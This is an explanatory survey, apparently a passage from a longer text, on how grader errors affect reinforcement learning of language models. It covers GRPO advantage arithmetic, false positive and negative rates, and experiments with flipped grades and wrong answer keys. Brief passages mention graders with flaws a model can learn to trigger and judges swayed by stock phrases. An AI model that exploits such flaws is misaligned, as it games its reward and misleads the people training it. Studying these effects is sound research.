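# Noisy and Randomised Graders in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models

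## How a grade becomes a training update, and where chance enters

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers usually apply it after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus. The grader can be a set of unit tests for code, an answer key for a maths problem, a second language model acting as a judge, or a person. When a program can check the answers, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and they often call the grader a verifier.

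Graders make mistakes. A test suite may miss the one input on which a program fails, and a checker that expects 1/3 may reject 12/36. The training program receives only the grade, so a mistaken grade affects the update in the same way as a correct one. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some find that random mistakes only slow training, others find lasting damage, and some report that models improve even when rewards are unrelated to correctness. Most of the experiments date from 2025 and 2026 and use models of about 3 to 9 billion parameters, which are small compared with commercial systems. Part of the disagreement arises because researchers use "noise" to mean several different things, which take some arithmetic to tell apart.

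### From grades to probabilities

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, divide one round of training into four steps. The trainer takes a prompt $x$ and samples a group of $G$ rollouts, which are separate attempts $y_1,\dots,y_G$ by the current model. The grader gives each rollout a reward $r_i$, usually 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The trainer turns the rewards into advantages $A_i$, which measure how far each rollout lies above or below the average of its group. Then it changes the model's parameters $\theta$ by

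$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to answer $y_i$, and its gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction to move the parameters to make that answer more likely. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the overall step size. The update makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative. An answer with zero advantage contributes nothing to the update. This is called the policy-gradient update, where the "policy" is the model being trained.

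Most of the studies of noisy grading compute the advantages with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network of comparable size to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's own average as the yardstick:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Here $m$ is the average of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation, a measure of their spread. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the same advantage. If a rollout reaches the right number through a faulty argument, the update reinforces the faulty steps along with the number, even with a perfect answer key. The advantages in a group also sum to zero, so a wrong grade on one rollout changes the advantages of all the others.

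Clipping limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the model. Trainers often take several update steps on the same rollouts, and *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reports that doing so without any limit often leads to destructively large changes. Clipping uses the ratio of a token's probability under the updated model to its probability when it was sampled. With a clipping range of 0.2, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage stops improving the training objective once the ratio passes 1.2, and lowering the probability of a token with a negative advantage stops improving it once the ratio drops below 0.8. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, training averaged −0.39 without any limit and 0.82 with this clipping range.

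The clipping limit is relative, so a token with a probability of 1 per cent can rise to 1.2 per cent before clipping takes effect, and a token at 50 per cent can rise to 60 per cent. Clipping removes the incentive to go beyond the limit but does not prevent it. The ratio equals 1 on the first step after sampling, so clipping has no effect until the trainer takes a second step on the same rollouts. The original *DeepSeekMath* run took only one step on each set of rollouts, so clipping had no effect in that run.

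### Measuring how often a grader errs

For a grader that just accepts or rejects, the false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that it accepts a wrong answer, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the probability that it rejects a right one. Youden's index puts them together:

$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

A right answer gets an average reward of $1-\text{FNR}$ and a wrong answer gets FPR, so $J$ is the first minus the second. A perfect grader has $J=1$ and a coin flip has $J=0$. A grader with negative $J$ rewards wrong answers more than right ones on average. A test suite that accepts 10 per cent of wrong programs and rejects 20 per cent of right ones has $J=0.7$. Rad and colleagues use the sign of $J$ to explain when a model learns at all.

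Describing a grader by two fixed rates assumes that the rates are the same for every prompt and answer, and that the chance of a misgrade depends only on whether the answer is correct. Errors that fit these assumptions are independent noise. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) state the assumptions in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* and acknowledge that real graders can break them, for instance when a stock phrase makes a judge more likely to accept an answer. Errors that recur whenever the same kind of answer or question appears are systematic. When errors are systematic, the FPR is an average over the wrong answers the model currently writes, so it shifts as the model changes.

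### A group of eight

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and the grader accepts $k$ of them. The population standard deviation of the eight rewards (dividing by eight, not seven) is $\sqrt{k(8-k)}/8$, and the advantages follow from it.

| Attempts and grades | Accepted | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 right, 4 wrong, no errors | 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
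| 4 right, 4 wrong, one wrong answer accepted | 5 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 4 right, 4 wrong, one right answer rejected | 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 1 right, 7 wrong, no errors | 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 1 right, 7 wrong, one wrong answer accepted | 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 wrong, no errors | 0 | none | 0 |
| 8 wrong, one accepted | 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

If a group has four right and four wrong answers, accepting one wrong answer raises its advantage from −1 to +0.77. The advantage of each right answer falls from +1 to +0.77, and that of each wrong answer still rejected falls from −1 to −1.29. The error makes the update worse, but four of the five answers it favours are still right.

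But when all eight answers are wrong, correct grading produces no update because all the grades are the same. If the grader wrongly accepts one, that answer receives +2.65, exactly as a single correct answer to a hard problem would. False acceptances therefore have the most effect where correct answers are rare. Similarly, if all eight answers are right and the grader rejects one, that answer receives −2.65. If the grader rejects the only right answer in a group, the group produces no update and training loses the correct example.

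The more rarely the model solves a problem, the larger the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If a grader has an FPR of 5 per cent and never rejects a right answer, about 5 per cent of accepted answers are wrong on a problem that the model solves half the time, and about 83 per cent are wrong on a problem that it solves once in a hundred attempts. At the same FPR, if the errors are independent, roughly a third of groups with eight wrong answers will contain at least one false acceptance. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, makes the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including false positives.

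Some of this lopsidedness comes from dividing by the standard deviation. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) observed that the division gives extra weight to questions the model finds very easy or very hard, and they proposed leaving it out. This leaves the centred advantage, which is the reward minus the group average. The lone false acceptance then receives +0.875, against +0.375 for the false acceptance in the evenly split group. The ratio between the two falls from about 3.4 to 2.3.

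One answer can have a large advantage without the group as a whole producing a large update. Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for accept-or-reject grades, the GRPO update equals the group's standard deviation multiplied by a contrast, which is the average gradient of the accepted answers minus that of the rejected ones. The multiplier is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 for a single acceptance in a group of eight, and zero for a unanimous group. Other things being equal, a group of eight wrong answers with one accepted by mistake therefore changes the model less than an evenly split group. But its contrast only compares one wrong answer with seven others, so it carries no information about how to get the problem right.

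Using recorded solve rates for the 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44 per cent of groups of eight answers would be unanimous, either all correct or all incorrect. These groups would produce no update under a perfect grader. A single grading error in one of them raises the multiplier from zero to 0.33, two-thirds of its value for an evenly split group.

### Five things that go by the name of noise

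A language-model judge can give the same answer different scores on different runs, because it samples its verdict one token at a time. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran a Qwen 3 judge three times on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and got the same verdict all three times in 61.3 per cent of cases. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 14 judges on the same benchmark and measured each one's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. Those judges scored between 0.92 and 0.99, while the Qwen 3 judge in *Rating Roulette* scored 0.56. The result from *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual lists, is in between, with five runs of one judge agreeing completely on 86 to 90 per cent of samples.

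Settings may explain some of the spread. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, attributed between 38 and 100 per cent of a judge's run-to-run variation to the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. A consistent judge can still be inaccurate. In *Reliability without Validity*, Qwen 3 8B was the most self-consistent judge on MT-Bench, yet it changed its verdict on 19 per cent of items when the order of the two answers was swapped.

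Experimenters create another kind of noise by randomly flipping some of a reliable grader's grades. They then know the error rates, but they still have to decide what to flip. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on short Python problems with three unit tests each and compared four designs. They flipped single test results, all the results of one rollout, one test's results across the group, or every result in the group, and they drew new flips each time a problem came up again. With a flip probability $p$, all four designs turn a test score of $r$ into the same expected score, $p+(1-2p)r$.

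Flipping a whole group's grades together doesn't produce the same updates as flipping each grade separately. A whole-group flip reverses every advantage, so an evenly split group trains the model towards its wrong answers and away from its right ones for that step. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, the flip marks them all correct, but the group still gives no update because the grades are identical. Flipping each grade separately with a probability of 10 per cent instead leaves 57 per cent of these all-wrong groups with at least one wrong answer marked correct. Results from whole-group flips are therefore weak evidence about a grader that errs one answer at a time, even when the error rates match.

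A wrong answer key involves no chance once someone has written it. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) studies training on data with incorrect annotations. If a problem has one right answer and the key lists another, the grader rejects every right answer, so the FNR for that problem is 1 and $J$ equals minus the FPR. The group gives no update unless a rollout matches the false key, in which case the update favours that rollout. The same thing happens each time the problem returns. If a tenth of the keys in a dataset are wrong, $J$ over the whole dataset may be near 0.9, but most problems have a $J$ of 1 and the rest have zero or less.

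A grader that accepts each answer with probability $c$, regardless of its content, has an FPR of $c$ and an FNR of $1-c$, so $J$ is zero for any $c$. Before clipping, each answer's expected advantage is also zero, but the individual updates are not small. If the reward is a fair coin flip, on average only one group of eight in 128 receives identical rewards and so produces no update, which means nearly every prompt still changes the model. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) tested rewards of this kind and, according to Plesner and colleagues' summary, found that Qwen models can learn from incorrect reward signals.

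A trainer can also introduce chance deliberately by running a strong checker, which is more reliable and more expensive than the ordinary grader, on a random share of answers. Cai and colleagues send a random fraction of the answers that a rule-based grader has rejected to a small language model, count how many rejections it overturns, and divide that count by the fraction to estimate the total number of false negatives. If the trainer rechecks one rejection in ten and the checker overturns three, the estimate is thirty false negatives. In an audit, the trainer applies the same idea to accepted answers, sending each to the strong checker with a chosen probability $q$.

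## The view that random grading errors slow learning without changing its result

If a grader's errors are independent and $J$ is positive, right answers still receive higher rewards on average than wrong ones. Each update then moves the model in the right direction on average, but by less than under a perfect grader, and training for longer should make up the difference. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate", meaning that noise changes how fast a model learns but not its final accuracy. They give the most complete argument for the view, because they derive a whole learning curve from the two error rates and then test part of it by training a model.

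### The gap between right and wrong answers

Take a single prompt and let $p$ be the share of the model's answers to it that are wrong. The grader's acceptance rate over all answers is then

$$q = (1-p)(1-\text{FNR}) + p\,\text{FPR} = 1-\text{FNR}-Jp$$

The rewards are all 0 or 1, so their average is $q$ and their standard deviation is $\sigma=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. The expected advantages are therefore

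$$A_{\text{right}} = \frac{1-\text{FNR}-q}{\sigma} = \frac{Jp}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{\text{FPR}-q}{\sigma} = -\frac{J(1-p)}{\sigma}$$

and the gap between them is $J/\sigma$. For the earlier example of a test suite with $J=0.7$, $\sigma$ is just under 0.5 when the model is right half the time, and the gap is 1.41, against 2 for a perfect grader. With the centred advantage, which skips the division, the gap is simply $J$.

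To turn this gap into a learning curve, Rad and colleagues start with a model that has one adjustable number, a score $z$ with $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Raising $z$ makes wrong answers more likely. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to $z$ is $1-p$ for a wrong answer and $-p$ for a right one. The model samples wrong answers with probability $p$ and right ones with probability $1-p$, so the expected change in $z$ at each step is

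$$\Delta z = \eta\,p(1-p)\,(A_{\text{wrong}}-A_{\text{right}}) = -\eta\,p(1-p)\,\frac{J}{\sigma}$$

A small change in $z$ moves $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. If $t$ counts training steps, the share of wrong answers then follows

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Every factor on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines which way $p$ moves. On average, $p$ shrinks towards zero if $J$ is positive and grows towards one if $J$ is negative. If $J=0$, $p$ only drifts by chance. The size of $J$ affects the speed. Rad and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a grader with $J=0.5$ needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one.

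The factor $p^2(1-p)^2$ also makes learning slow on prompts the model nearly always or nearly never gets right. If it never gets a prompt right, $p$ equals one and stays there, even with a perfect grader. Rad and colleagues accept this limit. In their analysis, training can only shift probability between answers the model already gives, so some of those answers must be right at the start.

The result still holds when there are several correct methods and several kinds of mistake. The speed gains an extra positive factor, but the sign of $J$ still decides the direction. Among the correct methods, the one that was most common at the start gradually replaces the others, with or without noise. Clipping doesn't change the average path as long as the steps are small. However, the model still assumes independent noise, and *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) lists it as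 one of four theories that make this assumption.

Noise does change the endpoint when training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. This common addition is called a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. In Rad and colleagues' equations, $p$ then settles where the penalty balances the push from the rewards, and a smaller $J$ weakens that push. Suppose the model starts out right half the time and the penalty has a tenth of the weight of the reward term. Wrong answers settle at about 7 per cent under a perfect grader and at about 12 per cent under one with an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.1. So "rate, not fate" strictly applies only to training without this penalty, which Rad and colleagues and Plesner and colleagues both switched off in their experiments.

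### How the last errors disappear

Near the end of training, $p$ is small, and the equation has simple approximate solutions that depend on whether the grader ever rejects correct answers.

If FNR is zero, almost every answer passes and the standard deviation shrinks along with $p$, as $\sigma\approx\sqrt{Jp}$. The solution is

$$p \approx \frac{4}{\eta^2 J t^2}$$

With an FPR of 0.2, $J$ is 0.8 and wrong answers decay as $5/(\eta^2t^2)$, compared with $4/(\eta^2t^2)$ for a perfect grader. The final stage therefore takes only about 12 per cent longer.

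If FNR is above zero, the grader keeps rejecting some right answers however good the model becomes. The standard deviation levels off at $\sigma_0=\sqrt{\text{FNR}(1-\text{FNR})}$, and the solution is

$$p \approx \frac{\sigma_0}{\eta J t}$$

With an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.1, $\sigma_0$ is 0.3 and $J$ is 0.7, so the share of wrong answers falls as about $0.43/(\eta t)$. The table gives the value of $\eta t$ at which each formula reaches a given share of wrong answers. Because $\eta$ is the step size of the simplified model, only the ratios between these values apply to real training.

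| Wrong answers left | Perfect grader | FPR 0.2, FNR 0 | FPR 0.2, FNR 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 20 | 22 | 43 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63 | 71 | 429 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 224 | 4,286 |

False negatives do so much damage here because they hide the few remaining mistakes. Suppose one answer in a hundred is wrong. With an FPR of 0.2 and no false negatives, every rejected answer is wrong and stands out in its group. If the FNR rises to 0.1, about 93 per cent of the rejected answers are right, so rejection becomes a poor guide to which answers to discourage.

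However, the formulas overstate the difference because they assume very large groups. When FNR is zero, the gap $J/\sigma$ grows without limit as $\sigma$ shrinks. But in a group of eight, no advantage can exceed 2.65, which caps the gap at $2.65J$. Small groups change the predicted path as well as adding random fluctuation around it, and Rad and colleagues account only for the fluctuation. The same calculation for groups of eight gives a final decay of about $0.47/(\eta t)$ with an FPR of 0.2 and no false negatives, and about $0.61/(\eta t)$ when the FNR is 0.1. False negatives still slow the end of training, but by a constant factor of about 1.3.

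When errors are independent, the rule about the sign of $J$ holds for groups of any size above one, because the gap is $J$ times a positive number.

### Two passes through ten thousand Python problems

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B, using 10,239 Python problems for training and 594 for validation. They ran unit tests on each program, then flipped each rollout's pass-or-fail result independently at random, with fixed error rates. Each run used groups of eight rollouts and lasted 1,410 steps, or two passes through the training problems. They repeated every setting five times. The untrained model solved about 12.8 per cent of the validation problems at the first attempt.

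| $J$ | FPR | FNR | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of learning changes where it should according to the theory. The model improved even with a grader that rejected 70 per cent of right answers. The gains are also roughly proportional to $J$. The run with $J=0.7$ gained 73 per cent as much as the clean run, and the two runs with $J=0.3$ gained 40 and 23 per cent as much.

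These results are good evidence that random grading errors slow learning, but weak evidence that they leave the final result unchanged. The noisy runs were still behind after two passes, which would also be the case if they were going to level off at a lower score. Rad and colleagues say they remain agnostic about where the curves would end.

The late-time formulas predict that, of the two runs with $J=0.3$, the one with no false negatives finishes ahead. The opposite happened, although Rad and colleagues cite the difference between the runs as support for the formulas. The likely explanation is that neither run came anywhere near the final stage. Right answers were still rare, which is when false positives do the most harm. At a solve rate of 12.8 per cent, the group-of-eight calculation gives a gap about a quarter larger for the run with only false negatives than for the run with only false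 positives. With an FPR of 0.7, 94 per cent of the groups in which every answer is wrong also produce a useless update. However, the two results differ by only about eight validation problems.

The collapse at $J=-0.1$ is also faster than the theory predicts. The model lost 12.6 points with this slightly misleading grader but gained at most 3.2 with a grader at $J=0.3$. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating model writes longer answers, which hit the length limit and automatically receive a reward of zero. Correct answers that run too long then count as failures, which lowers $J$ further. If so, the error rates changed during the run, although the experiment had fixed them.

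*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports results for lower error rates on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. GRPO training without added errors reached an average accuracy of 48.4 per cent over six benchmarks. Adding 5 and 10 per cent false negatives lowered this to 48.2 and 47.8, and the same rates of false positives lowered it to 47.6 and 46.8. These are averages over three runs. The losses are small, but false positives again lowered accuracy more than false negatives that reduce $J$ by the same amount. Cai and colleagues also found that grading errors hurt maths training with an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2. On both Qwen and Llama models, runs that corrected for the known error rates did better than runs that did not.

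*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested "fate" more directly, by tracking whether wrong answers that the grader accepts eventually disappear. It used three model families and test suites weak enough to accept some wrong programs without injected errors. The suites were still informative on average, so $J$ was well above zero. As the theory predicts, the share of wrong but accepted programs did not grow in any family. It fell in one and stayed flat in the other two, even when training continued to twice the planned length. The flat results could reflect a decline too slow for an experiment of this size to detect, and the paper leaves that question open.

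### Reversing a whole group

In their main experiment, Plesner and colleagues used whole-group flips instead. Their effect on the expected update is easy to work out without assuming an infinitely large group.

Let the rewards in a group be $r_1,\dots,r_G$, with average $m$ and standard deviation $s$. A flip replaces every $r_i$ with $1-r_i$. The average becomes $1-m$, and the spread doesn't change. The new advantage is

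$$\frac{(1-r_i)-(1-m)}{s} = -\frac{r_i-m}{s} = -A_i$$

If the flip happens with probability $p$ (now the flip probability, no longer the share of wrong answers), the expected advantage is

$$(1-p)A_i + p(-A_i) = (1-2p)A_i$$

The expected advantage is 0.6 times the clean one at a flip probability of 20 per cent, 0.2 times at 40 per cent, and zero at 50 per cent. With accept-or-reject grades, FPR and FNR both equal $p$, so the factor $1-2p$ equals $J$. The formula also covers partial scores, such as two tests passed out of three.

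The scaling applies to the average over possible flips, before clipping, while any single update is either fully right or fully reversed. Suppose an answer's advantage is +1 and its probability has risen to 1.4 times its old value, with clipping at 1.28. The objective for that answer is 1.28 without a flip and −1.4 with one, because clipping doesn't limit the penalty on an answer that has become more likely. At a flip probability of 20 per cent, the expected objective is 0.744, slightly less than the 0.768 that simple scaling would give. This difference pulls the probability ratio back towards the clipping range.

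The Adam optimiser, which both teams used, rescales each update according to the size of recent gradients, so an expected gradient 0.6 times as large doesn't necessarily move the model 0.6 times as far. Plesner and colleagues therefore use the formula to explain why learning is possible below 50 per cent noise, and do not claim that it predicts the speed of learning.

### Thirty passes through a small set

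The paper first appeared in April 2026, and a later revision added more runs. Plesner and colleagues mainly trained Qwen3 8B on Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), with 374 problems for training and 90 for validation. They sampled 16 rollouts per prompt. The reward was the share of a problem's three unit tests that the program passed. An answer without a proper code block received −0.25 instead, and they applied no noise to that penalty. They always evaluated the trained model with the correct test results.

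The model scored 0.487 before training. The table gives the average of two evaluations late in training, after steps 239 and 259, for noise that flips a whole group's grades.

| Flip probability | Runs | Late score | Difference from clean, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.890 | | |
| 5% | 3 | 0.882 | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
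| 15% | 4 | 0.885 | −0.5 | −2.7 to +1.7 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 25% | 4 | 0.876 | −1.4 | −3.5 to +0.8 |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

With up to 20 per cent noise, the average score stays within one point of clean training. The intervals are much wider than one point, however, and at 20 per cent noise the interval includes a loss of nearly three points. The intervals also cover only the variation between training runs on the same 90 problems, so a new set of problems would add uncertainty. Extra runs can change these numbers considerably. At 40 per cent noise, the best score was 0.769 in the original comparison, and the average best score was 0.817 after three more runs.

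The drop at 40 per cent is too large to put down to chance, and it mainly affects how reliably the model solves a problem. The best pass@1, counting only programs that pass all three tests, fell from 0.814 to 0.756, while the best pass@16 was 0.894 with and without the noise. The model could still solve as many problems in sixteen attempts, but it succeeded less often in one. At 50 per cent the final results varied widely between runs, and the interval for the difference includes values that are impossible on this scale.

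The reductions in gain at moderate noise look surprisingly small in Plesner and colleagues' experiment compared with Rad and colleagues'. At 20 per cent noise, the expected advantage is 0.6 times the clean one, yet the model made nearly all of the clean run's 40-point gain. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, noise at $J=0.7$ reduced the gain by more than a quarter. The number of passes through the data probably explains much of this difference. Plesner and colleagues used 48 prompts per step, so by step 259 the model had trained on each of the 374 problems about 33 times, with a fresh chance of a flipped grade each time. At 20 per cent noise, the grades would be correct on about 27 of those passes. Rad and colleagues made two passes. If noise only slows learning, it should reduce the gain much more in a short run than in one long enough to level off.

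This is the best support for the claim that random errors don't change the result of learning, but part of the gain may have come from the model learning to finish its answers rather than to program better. Early in training, the model often reached its length limit before writing any code. The penalty for a missing code block stayed accurate at every noise level, so every noisy run had a clean signal for learning to finish. Plesner and colleagues cannot say how much of the improvement came from this.

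Redrawing the flips on each pass also matters, because an error that recurred every time, such as one caused by a wrong answer key, would not average out.

### Flipping groups or single answers

Whole-group flips are also one of the mildest of the four designs that Plesner and colleagues compared. These are the final scores at a flip probability of 10 per cent, with the number of runs in brackets. GLM4 9B is a model from a different developer.

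| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.884 (4) | 0.884 (3) |
| All results in the group | 0.883 (6) | 0.895 (3) |
| One test's results across the group | 0.881 (2) | 0.869 (1) |
| All results of one rollout | 0.863 (2) | 0.835 (1) |
| Single test results | 0.852 (2) | 0.864 (1) |

Flipping grades for a whole group at once left Qwen3 8B within one point of its score under clean training. Flipping them separately for each rollout lowered its score by two to three points, even at half the noise level. Most settings were run only once or twice, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but separate flips did more harm in both models.

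Plesner and colleagues don't settle on a cause. One possible cause is groups in which all the answers are right, which become common as the model improves. If the grades for a whole group flip together, the group still produces no update. If each of 16 right answers has a separate 10 per cent chance of being flipped, 81 per cent of such groups produce an update that penalises right answers. If each test result flips separately, more than 99 per cent do. These updates cancel on average, but they add a lot of random movement late in training.

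Plesner and colleagues tested the other three designs at only one noise level, so the 20 per cent figure applies only to whole-group flips.

Plesner and colleagues also tried unequal error rates, in 25 combinations of FPR and FNR from 5 to 50 per cent. For each group, one random draw decided whether every pass became a fail, and another decided whether every fail became a pass. If only one change happens, all the grades become identical and the group produces no update, but if both happen, the grades reverse. Swapping the FPR and the FNR therefore leaves the chances of a correct, reversed or empty update unchanged, apart from a negligible effect of the code-block penalty. This means the experiment can't show which kind of error is worse, as they acknowledge.

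Two graders with the same error rates can lead to different amounts of learning. With both rates at 50 per cent, the two-draw design reached a best score of 0.781, while the design in which a single draw flipped the whole group reached an average best of 0.599. The 0.781 comes from only one random seed. A possible reason for the gap is that the two-draw design reverses a quarter of the updates and erases half of them, while the single-draw design reverses half.

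Evidence from other models and subjects is more limited. Llama 3.1 8B reached a best score of 0.658 with clean grades and between 0.643 and 0.678 with various levels of whole-group noise, with one run at each noisy setting. On graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3 8B rose from 0.540 to 0.600 with clean grades, to 0.604 at 5 per cent noise and to 0.603 at 30 per cent. Each of these science results comes from a single run, and Plesner and colleagues used a different training algorithm for the science questions.

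### Two language models as judges

In their last comparison, Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a language model that read the program and predicted whether each test would pass. This produced grading errors that the researchers had not designed. With Qwen3 30B-A3B as the judge, the trained model's score peaked at 0.871 and ended at 0.869. With the smaller Qwen3 4B, it peaked at 0.704 and ended at 0.652. Clean training peaked at 0.900 on average.

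The result with the larger judge is consistent with the idea that an imperfect grader is good enough, with a loss of about three points. The result with the smaller judge is harder to reconcile with that idea. It accepted more than 90 per cent of correct programs, so false negatives were not the main problem, but a lower share of the programs it accepted were correct. The model trained with it reached its best score at step 39 and then got worse, while the judge's scores for the model kept rising. With fixed error rates and a positive $J$, the theory predicts slow improvement without a reversal. Rad and colleagues' equation allows for a decline if $J$ changes during training and becomes negative for the answers the model now writes.

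Plesner and colleagues ran each judge only once, and each judge graded a separate copy of Qwen3 8B as it trained, so the comparison can't isolate what made the smaller judge worse. Their records also don't establish exactly which reward rules the two runs used. Scores can fall even with clean grades, as Llama 3.1 8B's did, from 0.658 to 0.505. Qwen3 8B lost less than two points from its peak under clean grading and about five under the 4B judge.

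## The view that grading errors do lasting damage

Two groups of researchers argue that grading errors that recur on every pass instead of averaging out leave a model permanently worse than clean training would. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang studied wrong answer keys. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built graders with flaws that a model could learn to trigger.

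### A set of wrong keys that contained right ones

*Spurious Rewards* made the surprising claim that a model trained on answer keys that were all wrong scored within 5 points of a cleanly trained one on MATH-500, a test of 500 maths problems. The keys were answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had given to problems in the DeepScaleR collection, and a checking program had marked them all as incorrect. Zhu and Kang started from this claim, checked 20 of the keys by hand and found that eight were correct.

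This was because some problems have several valid answers, of which the original key listed only one, and because the checking program failed to recognise some correct answers written in an unexpected form. Zhu and Kang therefore asked GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem and used a symbolic maths checker to compare the supposedly wrong keys with these lists. They then had GPT-5 judge the keys that still looked wrong. They read 100 of the judge's decisions, added the mistakes they found to its instructions, and drew a new sample. The last sample of 100 contained no mistakes, which puts the judge's error rate below about 3 per cent.

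This procedure removed 16.4 per cent of the keys and left 12,769 problems with keys presumed wrong, though some may be correct. If only 16.4 per cent of the original keys were correct, a random sample of 20 would have only about a 1 per cent chance of containing eight or more correct ones. Any correct keys that remain would make the experiment understate the damage.

### What the wrong keys cost

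Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per problem and three passes through the data. They compared correct answer keys, wrong keys and a "format reward", which accepts any answer that the model puts in the required box. With wrong keys, accuracy ended 9.0 points below clean training on MATH-500, 10.0 points below on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, the last two being American mathematics competitions. The AIME gap is only six questions out of 60, taken from two years of the competition, but the gaps on all three tests are similar.

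Training with wrong answer keys also did no better than training with the format reward, and in places did up to 5.6 points worse. The model still beat its untrained version when it had one attempt at each problem, but that gain may reflect little more than learning to put an answer in the box.

The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong answer keys, from 1.5 points at 10 per cent to 9.8 points at 100 per cent. Zhu and Kang report measurable losses at 20 to 30 per cent and conclude that no level of noise is safe. In their comparison of noise levels, the loss was largest on AIME, at 11.4 points when every key was wrong.

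With several attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong keys scored up to 6.1 points below the untrained model in pass@k, while clean training raised pass@k. The wrong keys therefore made some problems harder for the model to solve at all, as well as making it less reliable on problems it could already solve. Answers also became 5 to 24 per cent shorter than after clean training. On AIME, their average length fell from 1,343 tokens to 932 when every key was wrong. Zhu and Kang take this as a sign of weaker reasoning, although length is only an indirect measure of it.

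Random keys did much more harm. Zhu and Kang gave each problem a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 as its answer, and accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. They stopped these runs after two passes because pilot runs had collapsed by then. A possible explanation is that the model seldom produces the random number, so most groups get no update and the rest are updated on accidental matches. In a group of 16, a lone match has an advantage of +3.87. The data contain no correct keys, so no other updates counteract the accidental ones.

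Zhu and Kang then tested whether a better algorithm could make up for the wrong keys. With half the keys wrong, they compared plain GRPO with five variants:

- Dr. GRPO uses the centred advantage.
- TIS corrects for differences between the software that samples answers and the software that trains the model, and also skips unanimous groups.
- DAPO skips unanimous groups and raises the upper clipping limit.
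- SAPO adapts the clipping.
- PGFC is Cai and colleagues' correction for known error rates.

No variant beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on all the tests, and all of them ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below clean training. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026) adds that each variant lost more than 5 points on at least one test. It is a summary from the investment firm's research group, where Kang also works.

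This is weaker evidence against some variants than against others. The settings that Zhu and Kang list allow one update step per batch of rollouts, and clipping has no effect on the first step, so the experiment could not show much benefit from SAPO or from DAPO's clipping rule. PGFC used the true noise rate, but it assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted, which is false when the answer key is wrong.

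### How training reinforces a repeated mistake

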